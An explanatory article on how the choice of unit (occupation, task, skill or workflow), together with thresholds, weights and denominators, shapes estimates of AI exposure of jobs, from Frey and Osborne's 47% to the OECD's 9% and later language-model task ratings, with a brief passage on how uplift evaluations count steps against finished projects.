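# How the choice of unit of analysis shapes estimates of AI exposure, capability and risk

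## What can be counted: occupations, tasks, skills and workflows

In studies of AI and work, the unit of analysis is the thing researchers rate or test. It may be an occupation, a task within an occupation, a skill that many tasks draw on, or a whole piece of work from start to finish. Researchers who test AI systems for dangerous abilities face a similar choice, since they can test a model on one question, one laboratory step or a complete project. The choice can greatly change the result. According to a review of automation forecasts by the research group Epoch AI, the much-quoted estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation came from scoring whole occupations, while the estimate of 9% across OECD countries came from scoring the tasks within them.

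Most recent studies of work estimate exposure, the degree to which AI could speed up or perform the work. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) counts a task as exposed if access to a current AI system could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. This test comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, whose ratings are still the field's main benchmark. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual measures assess whether automation is feasible and ignore the economic, legal and social factors that decide how fast employers adopt it. A paralegal whose drafting goes twice as fast has the same exposure score whether they lose the job or take on more cases.

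### A paralegal in four units

Much of this research takes its units from O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors and that describes 923 occupations in detail.

An occupation is a category of jobs in an official classification. O*NET's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* page reports 376,200 people in this category in 2024, with job titles that include immigration paralegal, legal clerk and real estate paralegal. A rating at this level gives them all the same score, even if their daily work differs.

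A task is one described activity within an occupation. The same page lists 14 for paralegals, including reviewing contracts and briefs, gathering statutes and court decisions, filing pleadings with court clerks, and appraising property for estate planning. A language model can draft a contract much more easily than it can inspect the contents of a house, but a single rating for the occupation has to combine both kinds of work.

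A skill is a human capability used in many tasks. O*NET lists 12 skills for paralegals, including writing and critical thinking, and separately lists abilities such as written comprehension. The distinction matters little for counting, so "skill" can cover both.

A workflow is the linked sequence of tasks that produces a usable result. A paralegal might collect a client's records, research the law, draft a motion, correct it after the attorney's comments and file it before the deadline. Most of these steps appear in some form among the 14 tasks, but the page presents them as a plain list, and the table of contents for the current release of O*NET lists no table linking one task to the next. Researchers who want to score workflows therefore have to build the sequences themselves. An end-to-end test of this workflow would score only the filed motion, so if the draft cites a case that does not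 exist and nobody notices, good work in the other steps gets no credit.

O*NET also has layers between the task and the occupation. Its *Task Statements* file holds 18,838 tasks, each belonging to exactly one occupation. The levels above tasks are 2,087 detailed work activities, 325 intermediate activities and 41 general ones. A detailed activity can span several occupations. For example, one on the paralegal page, researching legal materials to aid decisions, would fit other legal jobs equally well. The *Tasks to DWAs* file has 24,087 links between tasks and detailed activities. A researcher who rates detailed activities makes about 2,000 judgements, each of which applies to every task linked to that activity. Rating tasks takes about nine times as many judgements, but it lets the rater notice when the same activity is harder in one occupation than in another.

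Some researchers use units smaller than the task. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) breaks detailed activities into "micro-actions", arguing that coarser units average away the differences that matter. However, its sequences are standard scripts written in the language of job descriptions rather than observations of people at work, so the finer unit does not by itself provide better evidence.

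### Why a count of skills needs another table

O*NET rates 10 essential skills and 25 transferable skills for 910 occupations. These ratings show how much writing matters to paralegals as a group, but not which of their 14 tasks depend on it. Another O*NET file, *Essential Skills to Work Activities*, contains 110 links that a panel of psychologists drew between skills and broad work activities, such as "Getting Information". A researcher who followed these links from a skill to a broad activity and then to the tasks below it would attach the skill to all of those tasks, including some that hardly use it.

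Suppose that AI writes as well as any paralegal. To turn this into a share of tasks, a researcher needs a table that matches skills to tasks, and also a rule for tasks that need several skills at once. Drafting a pleading takes writing, but it takes judgement about the case too. If six of the 14 tasks draw on writing and only two of them draw on nothing else, the exposed share is 43% when one matching skill is enough and 14% when AI must match them all. (These numbers are invented, but any study that starts from skills has to settle the point.)

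### The parts of an estimate

Studies often score one unit and report another. Mouchel and colleagues had AI models rate 18,796 pairs of occupation and task, but their headline result is that 30.1 million US workers, or 23.0%, are in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5. To get this figure, they averaged the ratings within each occupation and added up employment in the occupations above that threshold.

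Any estimate of this sort has five parts: a list of items, a test each item must pass, a threshold, a set of weights and a denominator.

The list of items being counted changes over time. An earlier edition of O*NET's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* page, with wage data for 2023, listed 12 tasks. The current page adds managing attorneys' calendars and summarising records, which both look easy for a language model. If AI could do six of the old 12 tasks and both of the new ones, the share of tasks it could do would rise from 50% to 57% without any change in AI.

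The test determines what counts as success. Halving the time a worker needs is a much lower bar than doing the task with no worker. Epoch AI distinguishes full automation of a task, partial automation that makes workers more productive, and deskilling, in which a less skilled person becomes able to do the task. It notes that much of the literature does not carefully separate them, and a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which is meant. In the 2023 benchmark, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. The 0.5 is a convention, and Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the benchmark with other values. They found 5.5 million workers above the 0.5 line when software-dependent tasks score 0, and 74.1 million when they score 1.

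A threshold turns a graded score into a yes or no. It can apply to a task (for example, a time saving of at least half) or to an occupation (for example, a score above 0.5), and many estimates use one of each.

Weights determine how much each item contributes to an estimate. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of massage therapists. About 44% of their tasks are exposed under the 2023 benchmark's weights, which count a core task as 1 and a supplemental task as one half. The researchers estimate that the exposed tasks, such as keeping treatment records and referring clients to other therapists, take up only 16% of working time. The 16% is approximate because it rests partly on a language model's ranking of which tasks take longer, but a share lower than 44% is unsurprising, since massage therapists spend most of the day giving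 massages.

The denominator is the total that a percentage refers to. For massage therapists, it changed from tasks to hours when the weights changed. It can also be workers, wages or finished projects.

### An example with three occupations

Three hypothetical occupations employ the same number of people, and each consists of ten tasks that all take the same time. AI can do nine of the tasks in the first occupation, five in the second and one in the third. These facts support at least five different headline findings.

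| What the headline counts | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | AI can do the task | 50% (15 of 30) |
| Workers | AI can do more than 70% of the tasks in their occupation | 33% |
| Workers | AI can do at least 50% of the tasks in their occupation | 67% |
| Workers | AI can do at least one task in their occupation | 100% |
| Occupations | AI can do every task | 0% |

All five figures are correct, and someone who reports 33% does not disagree about AI with someone who reports 100%. Only the figure in the first row does not depend on how the 15 exposed tasks are spread across the occupations. If each occupation had five of them, the exposed share of tasks would still be 50%, but no worker would be above the 70% threshold and every worker would meet the 50% threshold.

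Changing the threshold in the third row from "at least 50%" to "more than 50%" would exclude the middle occupation and lower the result from 67% to 33%. Unequal task lengths also affect the estimates. If the one task AI cannot do in the first occupation takes up half of the working day, the exposed share of tasks is still 50%, but the exposed share of hours falls to about 37%.

### Other reasons why estimates disagree

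Two studies can use the same unit and still produce very different estimates. Paralegals score 0.53 in the 2023 benchmark and 0.86 in the version of the new index that Mouchel and colleagues fitted to records of AI use. Both scores come from ratings of O*NET tasks, so the unit cannot explain the gap. Paralegals count as exposed under either score if the threshold is 0.5, but if it is 0.7, switching to the new score would add all 376,200 of them to the count of exposed workers.

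Part of the difference comes from the rater. The benchmark scores came from one AI model, GPT-4, while the new index combines seven. Those seven models' average scores ranged from 0.205 to 0.369, even though they rated the same tasks under identical instructions. The material given to a rater also affects the scores. Mouchel and colleagues ran their models once with little more than the task, its occupation and the scoring rules, and once with news and research passages, facts about the workplace and an instruction to find the step that takes up most of the time. In the version not fitted to usage records, the fuller material cut the number of workers above the line from 69.0 million to 39.0 million.

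The date of a rating matters because ratings describe the AI of their time, and some analyses in 2026 still used scores from 2023. Many newer ratings are lower, even though AI improved enormously over the same years. The rating for court reporters, for example, fell from 0.96 to 0.21. The new index changed the models, the instructions and the date together, so comparing it with the benchmark cannot show how much each change contributed to the difference.

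Possible use also differs from actual use. In March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while use of Claude covered 33%. The 33% is low partly because it leaves out other companies' products and gives only half weight to use in which Claude assists a person instead of completing the task.

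Where the work takes place can matter as much as any of these. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model to rate the same list of tasks for each of 124 economies. They asked whether existing technology, AI or not, could feasibly take over a meaningful part of the labour under local conditions. The exposed share of tasks ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Changing the threshold can also change the estimate even when the unit stays the same, as with the 70% and 50% thresholds in the table of headlines.

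### Uplift and dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Some of these evaluations let the model work alone. Others measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. If 5 of 50 volunteers finish an exercise with the internet and 20 of 50 finish it with AI, the uplift is 30 percentage points, or fourfold. The items may be exam questions, laboratory procedures or hacking exercises, but an evaluator still needs a test, a threshold and a denominator, and may score one thing and report another. The public usually wants to know about the weapon or the intrusion, while single steps are the easiest thing to score. Someone who completes nine of ten steps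 but fails at the last has no weapon, even though they would score 90% on a count of steps. Counting only finished projects can miss uplift, a problem that designers of biology trials have to account for. When almost nobody finishes, with or without AI, the test may show no uplift even if the AI helped with many of the steps.

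## From whole occupations to the jobs and tasks inside them

The usual explanation for the gap between 47% and 9% is that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, so a study that scores occupations will overstate the number of jobs at risk. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, points out that work also varies within an occupation. Junior consultants, for example, spend more time on administration and less time advising clients than senior ones.

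The objection is reasonable, but it explains less of the gap between the two estimates than people usually assume, because the estimates differ in statistical method as well as in unit of analysis. Both use the same expert judgements about 70 occupations and the same cut-off for high risk.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published *The Future of Employment* in 2013. It covered the machine learning and robotics of that time, years before today's language models, so its 47% estimate is now of historical interest.

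They began by collecting expert labels at a workshop in Oxford, where they and a group of machine-learning researchers read O\*NET's descriptions of occupations and judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do the work, assuming that enough data was available. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought equipment could do all of its tasks and a 0 if not. They labelled only the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They gave 37 of these a 1, according to *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019), a critical review published by the Melbourne Institute.

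The next step was to extend the labels to other occupations. Frey and Osborne chose nine O\*NET ratings for things that they expected machines to find difficult:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces
- creativity: originality and knowledge of fine arts
- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

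They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories, to predict the labels from these ratings. The classifier produces a number *f* for each occupation and converts *f* into a probability with the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*f*). An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, while 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12.

To check the classifier, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the other half, 100 times, with a different split each time. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the experts' labels followed a consistent pattern, though they could have been consistently wrong.

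Frey and Osborne applied the classifier to 702 occupations, including the 70 they had already labelled, so its predictions could replace the experts' labels. It classified waiters as at risk, though the experts had considered them safe.

Finally, they classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk. These occupations employed 47% of US workers in 2010. A further 19% worked in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% in occupations below 0.3. Paralegals fell in the high-risk group and lawyers in the low-risk group.

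The choice of 0.7 as the cut-off had a large effect. Using the same occupations and probabilities, Coelli and Borland recalculated the share as 64% at a cut-off of 0.5 and 31% at 0.9.

Frey and Osborne described the jobs as potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and did not try to estimate how many would actually disappear. They acknowledged that their method could not account for differences between jobs within an occupation.

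In Frey and Osborne's study, a figure of 87% for a job is the estimated probability that the whole occupation belongs with those that machines could take over entirely. It is easy to misread as a measure of the job's tasks. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, asked about two such readings, that every task is 87% automatable and that machines can do 87% of the tasks completely.

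Brandes and Wattenhofer tried to estimate task scores from these probabilities. They looked for scores whose time-weighted average would match the occupation's score, while giving similar scores to tasks that O\*NET lists as related. For judges, who had a score of 40%, their method produced scores that made writing decisions on cases fully automatable, but researching legal issues and writing opinions on them not automatable. This result is hard to believe and suggests that an occupation's score holds too little information to recover reliable scores for its tasks.

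### How the same scores produced 9%

*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) uses PIAAC, the OECD's international survey of adult skills, to allow for differences between workers in the same occupation. Workers in the survey report how often they do things such as selling, giving presentations or working with their hands.

The researchers did not collect any new opinions about automation. They matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the US workers in the survey, which was difficult because the survey recorded only broad groups of occupations. A worker in a given group could have any of several probabilities. They dealt with this in steps:

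1. They gave each worker every probability that might apply.
2. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the probability from the worker's tasks and other characteristics.
3. They gave more weight to the candidate probabilities that were closest to the model's prediction for that worker.
4. They refitted the model and repeated the process until the weights stopped changing.

The model was "fractional", meaning that it was trained to predict an outcome that could take any value between 0 and 1. In the US, 9% of workers had a predicted score of at least 70%. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9%, and individual countries ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

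The 9% figure still rests on scores for whole occupations. The new step was to spread those scores across individual workers according to what the workers reported about themselves and their jobs. Arntz and colleagues call this approach task-based, and Epoch AI's review describes the 9% as a result of scoring tasks, but nobody judged whether a machine could do a particular task. Researchers did that later, in the studies of language models.

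Arntz and colleagues give two examples of why the scores should be lower. The original study gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of them work with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the probability was 92%, but only 4% work with neither.

The second example does not really support a change of unit. If 96% of salespeople deal with other people at work, and this makes the job hard to automate, the whole occupation should have had a lower score. The original labelling question already asked whether machines could do *all* of an occupation's tasks, so careful experts could have accounted for this without data on individual workers.

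The same three researchers later tried to isolate the effect of variation within occupations. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) reported that allowing for this variation, other things equal, lowers the share of US jobs at high risk from 38% to 9%. Both figures use the 70% cut-off, according to *No need for automation angst but automation policies*, a Das Progressive Zentrum essay that summarises this work. The essay suggests that workers specialise in parts of their occupation that are hard to automate.

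This comparison starts at 38% rather than 47%, so 9 of the 38 points between the two famous estimates are unrelated to variation within occupations. The change of unit explains all of the other 29 points (76% of the gap) only if nothing else that affects the estimate also changed.

### What averaging does to a fixed cut-off

Suppose five occupations each employ the same number of people, and a survey puts them all in one broad group. The table shows how the high-risk share changes as a model moves their scores closer to the group's average.

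| Occupation | Original score | Halfway to the average | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| **Workers above 0.7** | **60%** | **40%** | **0%** |
| **Workers above 0.5** | **60%** | **60%** | **100%** |

The average score is 0.58 in every column, and nobody's work has changed. But with a cut-off of 0.7, averaging lowers the share of workers at high risk from 60% to zero, and with a cut-off of 0.5, it raises the share to 100%. In general, complete averaging lowers the share to zero if the cut-off is above the average score and raises it to 100% if the cut-off is below it.

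The method behind the 9% pulls scores towards the average in two ways. The broad occupation groups blur the differences between the detailed occupations inside them, and the statistical model reproduces only the part of a score that its variables can explain. If the survey answers explained nothing, every worker would get the same average score, and if that average was below 0.7, nobody would be classed as high risk.

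Arntz and colleagues show the effect in their 2016 results. When they matched the original probabilities directly to workers, most workers had either a very high or a very low score. After the modelling, the scores were less extreme. Only the second set of scores had been through the model, so this comparison changes the amount of averaging as well as the unit.

Coelli and Borland think this kind of averaging explains most of the difference. They consider the survey too coarse to capture the differences between occupations, because it divides workers into only 39 groups and asks about a fixed list of tasks. They doubt that differences between workers in the same occupation matter much.

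Some evidence suggests that the broad groups are not the only cause. Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023) report in *The future of employment revisited* that a 2018 OECD study by Nedelkoska and Quintini used more detailed Canadian data, covering 440 occupations, and still found only 10% of US jobs at high risk. However, that study also predicted the scores with a statistical model, so the second kind of averaging could still have contributed.

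### Frey and Osborne's reply

In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) responded to the lower estimates. They accepted that data on individual workers has advantages but argued that variation within occupations "probably plays a minor role", since a taxi driver or cashier does much the same job everywhere. They also expected employers to reorganise work to suit new technology. For example, farm labourers' work in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, but nearly all farms in developed countries eventually adopted the tractor.

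The argument is more convincing for cashiers than for consultants, and the reply includes no measurements of how much tasks vary. Osborne and Frey similarly complain that the OECD's 2018 study attributed the lower estimate to variation within occupations without publishing the data to show it.

Osborne and Frey also criticised the variables in the 2016 model, which included sex, education and income. Such a model can give two accountants who do identical work different scores because one earns more. Osborne and Frey go too far when they say the approach was not really task-based, since most of the variables described tasks. But they are right that some of the variation between workers in the 9% estimate does not come from differences in what people do. The OECD's 2018 study left out demographic variables and put 14% of jobs at high risk across the countries it covered.

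Finally, they argued that their classifier's many very high and very low probabilities deserved some trust because it predicted hidden labels better than the OECD's simpler model did. Better accuracy is a good reason to prefer their classifier if the labels are right.

Estimates based on the same survey can also be much higher than 9%. The consultancy PwC, in PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), put up to 30% of UK jobs and 38% of US jobs at high risk, and PwC's *UK Economic Outlook* (2018) says that its UK figure came from PIAAC data on tasks. (That 38% is unrelated to the 38% in the US comparison by Arntz and colleagues.)

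### An Austrian test of the method

The clearest evidence of how much the method matters comes from Austria. Between December 2017 and January 2018, Lorenz and colleagues surveyed 35 people, 21 of them academics or machine-learning experts and 14 representatives of Austrian companies. They asked whether technology would replace the characteristic tasks of common occupations "to a significant degree" within ten years. This condition is easier to meet than Frey and Osborne's, which required machines to do every task.

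The researchers turned the answers into two kinds of score. For a yes-or-no model, they labeled an occupation only if at least 75% of the experts agreed about it, which left 45 occupations. For a fractional model, they used the share of experts who answered yes. Accountants had a share of 0.63, so they were included in the fractional model but not in the yes-or-no model. Accounting and bookkeeping clerks, at 0.93, were labeled yes in the yes-or-no model.

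They fitted both models to German workers in PIAAC, whose records had detailed occupation codes, and then predicted scores for Austrian workers. They again defined high risk as a score above 70%.

| Model | Task information | Experts who must agree | Jobs at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Each worker's own tasks | 90% | 57% |
| Yes or no | Each worker's own tasks | 75% | 45% |
| Yes or no | Each worker's own tasks | 50% | 24% |
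| Fractional | Each worker's own tasks | No minimum | 12% |
| Fractional | Median tasks in the occupation | No minimum | 20% |

The 45% and 12% estimates are both based on information about individual workers, so the unit of analysis cannot explain the difference between them. The 45% is close to Frey and Osborne's result for the US, and the 12% is the same as Arntz and colleagues' figure for Austria.

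Much of the difference comes from leaving out the occupations that experts disagreed about. A model trained only on clear cases puts most jobs firmly in one category or the other. If a simple majority is enough for a label, almost every occupation stays in, and the yes-or-no model's estimate falls from 45% to 24%. Frey and Osborne also labelled only the occupations they felt sure about, so the same effect probably raised their estimate.

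The two models ranked broad occupational groups similarly by exposure, with clerical workers at the top in both. Their estimates of how many workers are above the exposure threshold differed more.

Lorenz and colleagues consider the lower estimates more plausible, partly because the fractional model's predictions correlated more strongly with data held back for testing (0.68, against slightly above 0.6). This is weak evidence, since the fractional model was predicting the share of experts who said yes and the other model was predicting a label.

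### Problems with the labels

Both the 47% and the 9% depend on the original 70 labels, which Coelli and Borland argue are unreliable. Frey and Osborne said little about how the workshop reached its decisions, and some labels are surprising. For example, the experts considered accountants and auditors fully automatable, although O\*NET's task list for these jobs included interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and recommending changes in financial activities. Only 63% of the Austrian experts said yes for accountants, even though their question was less demanding.

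The wording of the question may have contributed. The experts had to assume that data would be available, so their labels did not account for the work of collecting information, which is an important part of many professional jobs. Of the 13 professional, managerial and technical occupations labelled 1, 12 had average or above-average ratings for "getting information".

Coelli and Borland also found that the scores conflict with the theory behind them. Frey and Osborne expected manual dexterity to protect jobs from automation, but occupations that need more of it tended to have higher predicted probabilities of automation. Brandes and Wattenhofer found individual scores that looked wrong. Frey and Osborne gave compensation and benefits managers a 96% probability of automation, but Brandes and Wattenhofer got 9.1% when they estimated it from related tasks in other occupations.

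Coelli and Borland tested whether the scores were still useful by comparing them with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018 in 701 occupations. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result was clearer when they used the full range of probabilities, with growth about 6.6 percentage points lower in an occupation scored 1 than in one scored 0.

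Most of that relationship disappeared when they also accounted for whether occupations were routine or non-routine, and manual or cognitive. The difference fell to 2.7 points and was no longer significant. Routine office and sales occupations grew by only about 1%, while the other three categories grew by 11% to 12%. The scores therefore contained some information about employment, but an older, simpler classification already provided most of it.

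This was an early test of an estimate that looked ahead "a decade or two", and employment also depends on factors such as consumer demand and the age of the population. Personal care aides, for instance, were in the high-risk group, but their number rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million. Frey and Osborne had not set out to forecast employment, so Coelli and Borland asked only whether the scores had any explanatory power. Their results are a reason to doubt the labels, and therefore to doubt the 9% as much as the 47%. The results do not show whether occupations or individual jobs are the better unit.

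### How much of the gap comes from the unit

The Austrian study offers the best basis for estimating the effect of the change of unit, because it changes the task information while keeping the experts and the type of model the same. Using each worker's own tasks instead of the occupation's median tasks lowered the high-risk share from 20% to 12%. An earlier calculation by Bowles, which Lorenz and colleagues cite, applied Frey and Osborne's scores directly to Austrian occupations and put 54% of jobs at high risk. The change of unit therefore accounts for 8 of the 42 points between 54% and 12%, or about a fifth.

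This is only a rough guide to the US gap. The researchers did not run the yes-or-no model with median tasks, and the unit could have a larger effect in that model. The 54% also comes from different experts. At the high end, the US comparison by Arntz and colleagues implies that the unit accounts for about three quarters of the gap, but only if none of the fall from 38% to 9% came from averaging.

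The change of unit seems to explain some of the difference between 47% and 9%, probably closer to a fifth than to three quarters. Most of the rest comes from how the researchers turned uncertain opinions into scores, and how far their models pulled those scores towards the average before applying a 70% cut-off.

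## Adding up task ratings into a score for an occupation

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) rated individual tasks, which nobody did for the 9% estimate, and then combined the ratings into a score for each occupation. These scores are the 2023 benchmark discussed earlier. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) warn that the scores' limitations have grown as people apply them to times and places further from the ones they describe.

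Rating tasks lets researchers score an occupation as partly exposed. To calculate that score, they have to decide how much weight to give each kind of exposure and what share of the job each task makes up. The first decision can change the number of exposed workers more than tenfold, even though the unit scored is always a task.

### How people and GPT-4 rated the tasks

The raters applied the test described earlier, a time saving of at least half at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. There are four possible answers:

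- **E0, no exposure:** the model saves less than half the time, or makes the work worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a chatbot alone could halve the time.
- **E2, exposure with extra software:** a chatbot alone could not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.
- **E3, exposure with images:** halving the time would require a system that can handle images. Eloundou and colleagues merged this class with E2 in their analysis.

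The software in E2 does not have to exist. The rater only has to believe that someone could build it.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters would find it easy to apply, and set it fairly high because they expected actual time savings to be smaller than the ratings indicated.

People, including the researchers themselves, rated O\*NET's detailed work activities and some of its tasks, while GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation. The human raters mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to, which caused some odd results. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both casino cashiers, who hand over money in person, and online merchants, who do everything on a computer.

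GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on 80.8% of judgements about direct exposure. But each rated only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who picked that share of tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.22, compared with 0.65 when E1 and E2 counted equally.

### The formula and the headlines

An occupation's score is a weighted sum of its task ratings:

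score = *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *r* is the rating of a task and *s* is its share of the occupation, and the shares add up to 1. The rating is 1 for E1, 0 for E0, and a chosen weight *w* for E2 and E3. Eloundou and colleagues calculated a narrow score with *w* = 0, a middle score with *w* = 0.5 and a broad score with *w* = 1. They usually reported the middle score, reasoning that extra software takes extra investment.

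In the sum, each task contributes separately, so a slow task never delays the others. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that some tasks must come before others, and that their analysis would largely fail if task lists misrepresented how people work.

They estimated that 80% of US workers are in occupations with a middle score of at least 0.1, and 19% in occupations with a middle score of about 0.5 or more. The 19% figure falls to 3% with the narrow score and rises to 49% with the broad score.

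They describe the 19% as workers who may see at least half of their tasks affected. That is a loose description of a score that counts some tasks as half a task. The three hypothetical occupations below have ten equally weighted tasks each:

| Occupation | E1 tasks | E2 tasks | E0 tasks | Narrow score | Middle score | Broad score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
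| B | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three occupations have the same middle score, so a reader can't tell them apart from that score alone. In occupation A, a chatbot could speed up half of the tasks today. In occupation C, it couldn't speed up any of the tasks today, but it could speed up all of them with the right software.

### How much should software that does not exist count?

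Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the benchmark with other values of *w* and did the same with their own ratings. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5. One version of the new ratings counts all seven AI models equally, and the other, which they call calibrated, gives more weight to models whose ratings fit recorded use of Claude.

| Weight on E2 and E3 tasks | 2023 benchmark | New ratings, models count equally | New ratings, calibrated |
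|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

When the weight on E2 and E3 tasks goes from 0 to 1, the benchmark's count rises from about 4% of workers to 57%, although every task keeps the same label. The count is this sensitive because GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in E2 or E3 and only 13.5% in E1, so the change in weight adds about 0.41 to the average task score. The new models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in E2 or E3, so changing the weight raises their average score less.

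The weight also determines which study finds more exposure. At 0.5 or above, the calibrated ratings give a lower count than the benchmark, and at 0.25 or below they give a higher one. At the default weight, the calibrated count is 30.1 million, compared with 36.2 million for the benchmark, mainly because the newer models less often rated tasks as exposed through software that nobody has built. Six of the seven still gave the direct-exposure label more often than GPT-4 had.

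Part of this difference probably comes from the instructions. The 2026 rubric describes a chatbot that can browse the web, fill in forms and work in ordinary office software, so some tasks that needed extra software in 2023 now count as directly exposed. A weight of 0.5 on E2 therefore applies to a different set of tasks under each rubric.

Mouchel and colleagues call the weight a normative choice because it expresses how much unrealised potential should count, which further evidence about AI cannot settle. Two agencies could agree on every task label and still want different weights. An agency planning training for the next decade has much more reason to count software that does not exist yet than one paying for emergency support this year.

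Data can answer the narrower question of which weight best predicts AI use today. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, estimated that weight from British workers' reports of whether they use AI. With their main AI rater, the best weight was about 0.34, but the uncertainty range included 0.5. With most of the other eight raters it was also below 0.5, but with one it was 2.04, which would count a task that needs extra software about twice as much as one that a chatbot can speed up directly. An index with a weight of 0.5 predicted AI use about as well as one with the estimated weight.

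These results do not refute Mouchel and colleagues, since somebody still has to decide whether an exposure score should predict current use. But once a user has fixed the purpose, evidence helps them choose the weight. If the aim is to estimate exposure in 2030, for example, choosing the weight is a matter of forecasting how much of the software will exist by then, rather than a value judgement.

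### What context and calibration changed

The researchers also varied the material they gave the models and the way they combined the ratings. This gives four counts of workers above 0.5, all with *w* = 0.5:

| Material given to the models | Models count equally | Calibrated to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Little more than the task | 69.0 million | 49.9 million |
| Fuller context | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |

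In the calibrated ratings, adding context moved 136 occupations, with 19.8 million workers, below the line and none above it.

The fuller context contained news, research and workplace facts. It also included an instruction to split each task into two to five steps and base the label on the steps that take up most of the worker's time. For example, if a task consists of examining a patient and writing up the results, a model rating the whole task might label it E1 because of the writing, but a model following the instruction should label it E0 if the examination takes longer. The instruction in effect makes the unit smaller and adds a rule for combining ratings of steps into a rating of the task. It could explain much of the fall from 69.0 to 39.0 million, but Mouchel and colleagues added and removed all the context together, so its share of the fall is unknown.

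Calibration lowered the count because it favored the model with the lowest ratings, a reason that has little to do with what AI can do. The researchers weighted the models so that their combined ratings matched records of Claude use as closely as possible. Only 7.6% of the matched tasks had any recorded use, so most of the target values were zero, and Qwen3's low ratings fit them best. Qwen3 received 51% of the weight, and two models received none.

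The choice also affects who counts as exposed. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 falls from 4.7% under the benchmark to 0.5% under the calibrated index with context. Among the highest-paid fifth, the share rises from 34.2% to 38.4%, even though the total number of exposed workers falls. A retraining programme that used the calibrated index would spend more of its money on well-paid workers, partly because Claude's users tend to do the kind of work those workers do. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated version for describing capability, which seems right.

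None of the four counts is a reliable measure of exposure in 2026. The raters were fairly small models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, but under the rubric they had to judge the most capable systems available. The researchers suggest that this may have made the ratings too conservative. They also had no external human check on the labels.

### Counting hours instead of tasks

Barbers had fairly high exposure in the 2023 study. Eloundou and colleagues said this was because the score ignored how important each task is to the job. The study gives core tasks double weight, but this helps only a little, since a core task may take five minutes of the day or five hours.

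In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) estimated each task's share of an occupation's work. In O\*NET surveys, workers report whether they do a task and, if so, how often. Bouquet and Sheffi converted the answers into yearly counts, with "daily" as 260 and "hourly or more" as 2,080. They averaged these across workers, counting those who never do the task as zero, and divided each task's average by the total for the occupation.

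O\*NET does not record how long tasks take, so the method assumes that every task in an occupation takes the same time each time someone does it. The table shows the results for farm labour contractors, who recruit and manage agricultural workers. The last column shows what the shares would be if directing and transporting workers took three times as long as the other tasks, which is an invented figure.

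| Task | Times a year | Estimated share of work | Share if transport takes three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise contracted employees | 471 | 24% | 22% |
| Employ foremen to deal with workers | 354 | 18% | 16% |
| Pay wages | 343 | 17% | 16% |
| Provide food, water and sanitation | 287 | 15% | 13% |
| Recruit and hire workers | 246 | 13% | 11% |
| Supply tools | 142 | 7% | 7% |
| Direct and transport workers to sites | 116 | 6% | 16% |

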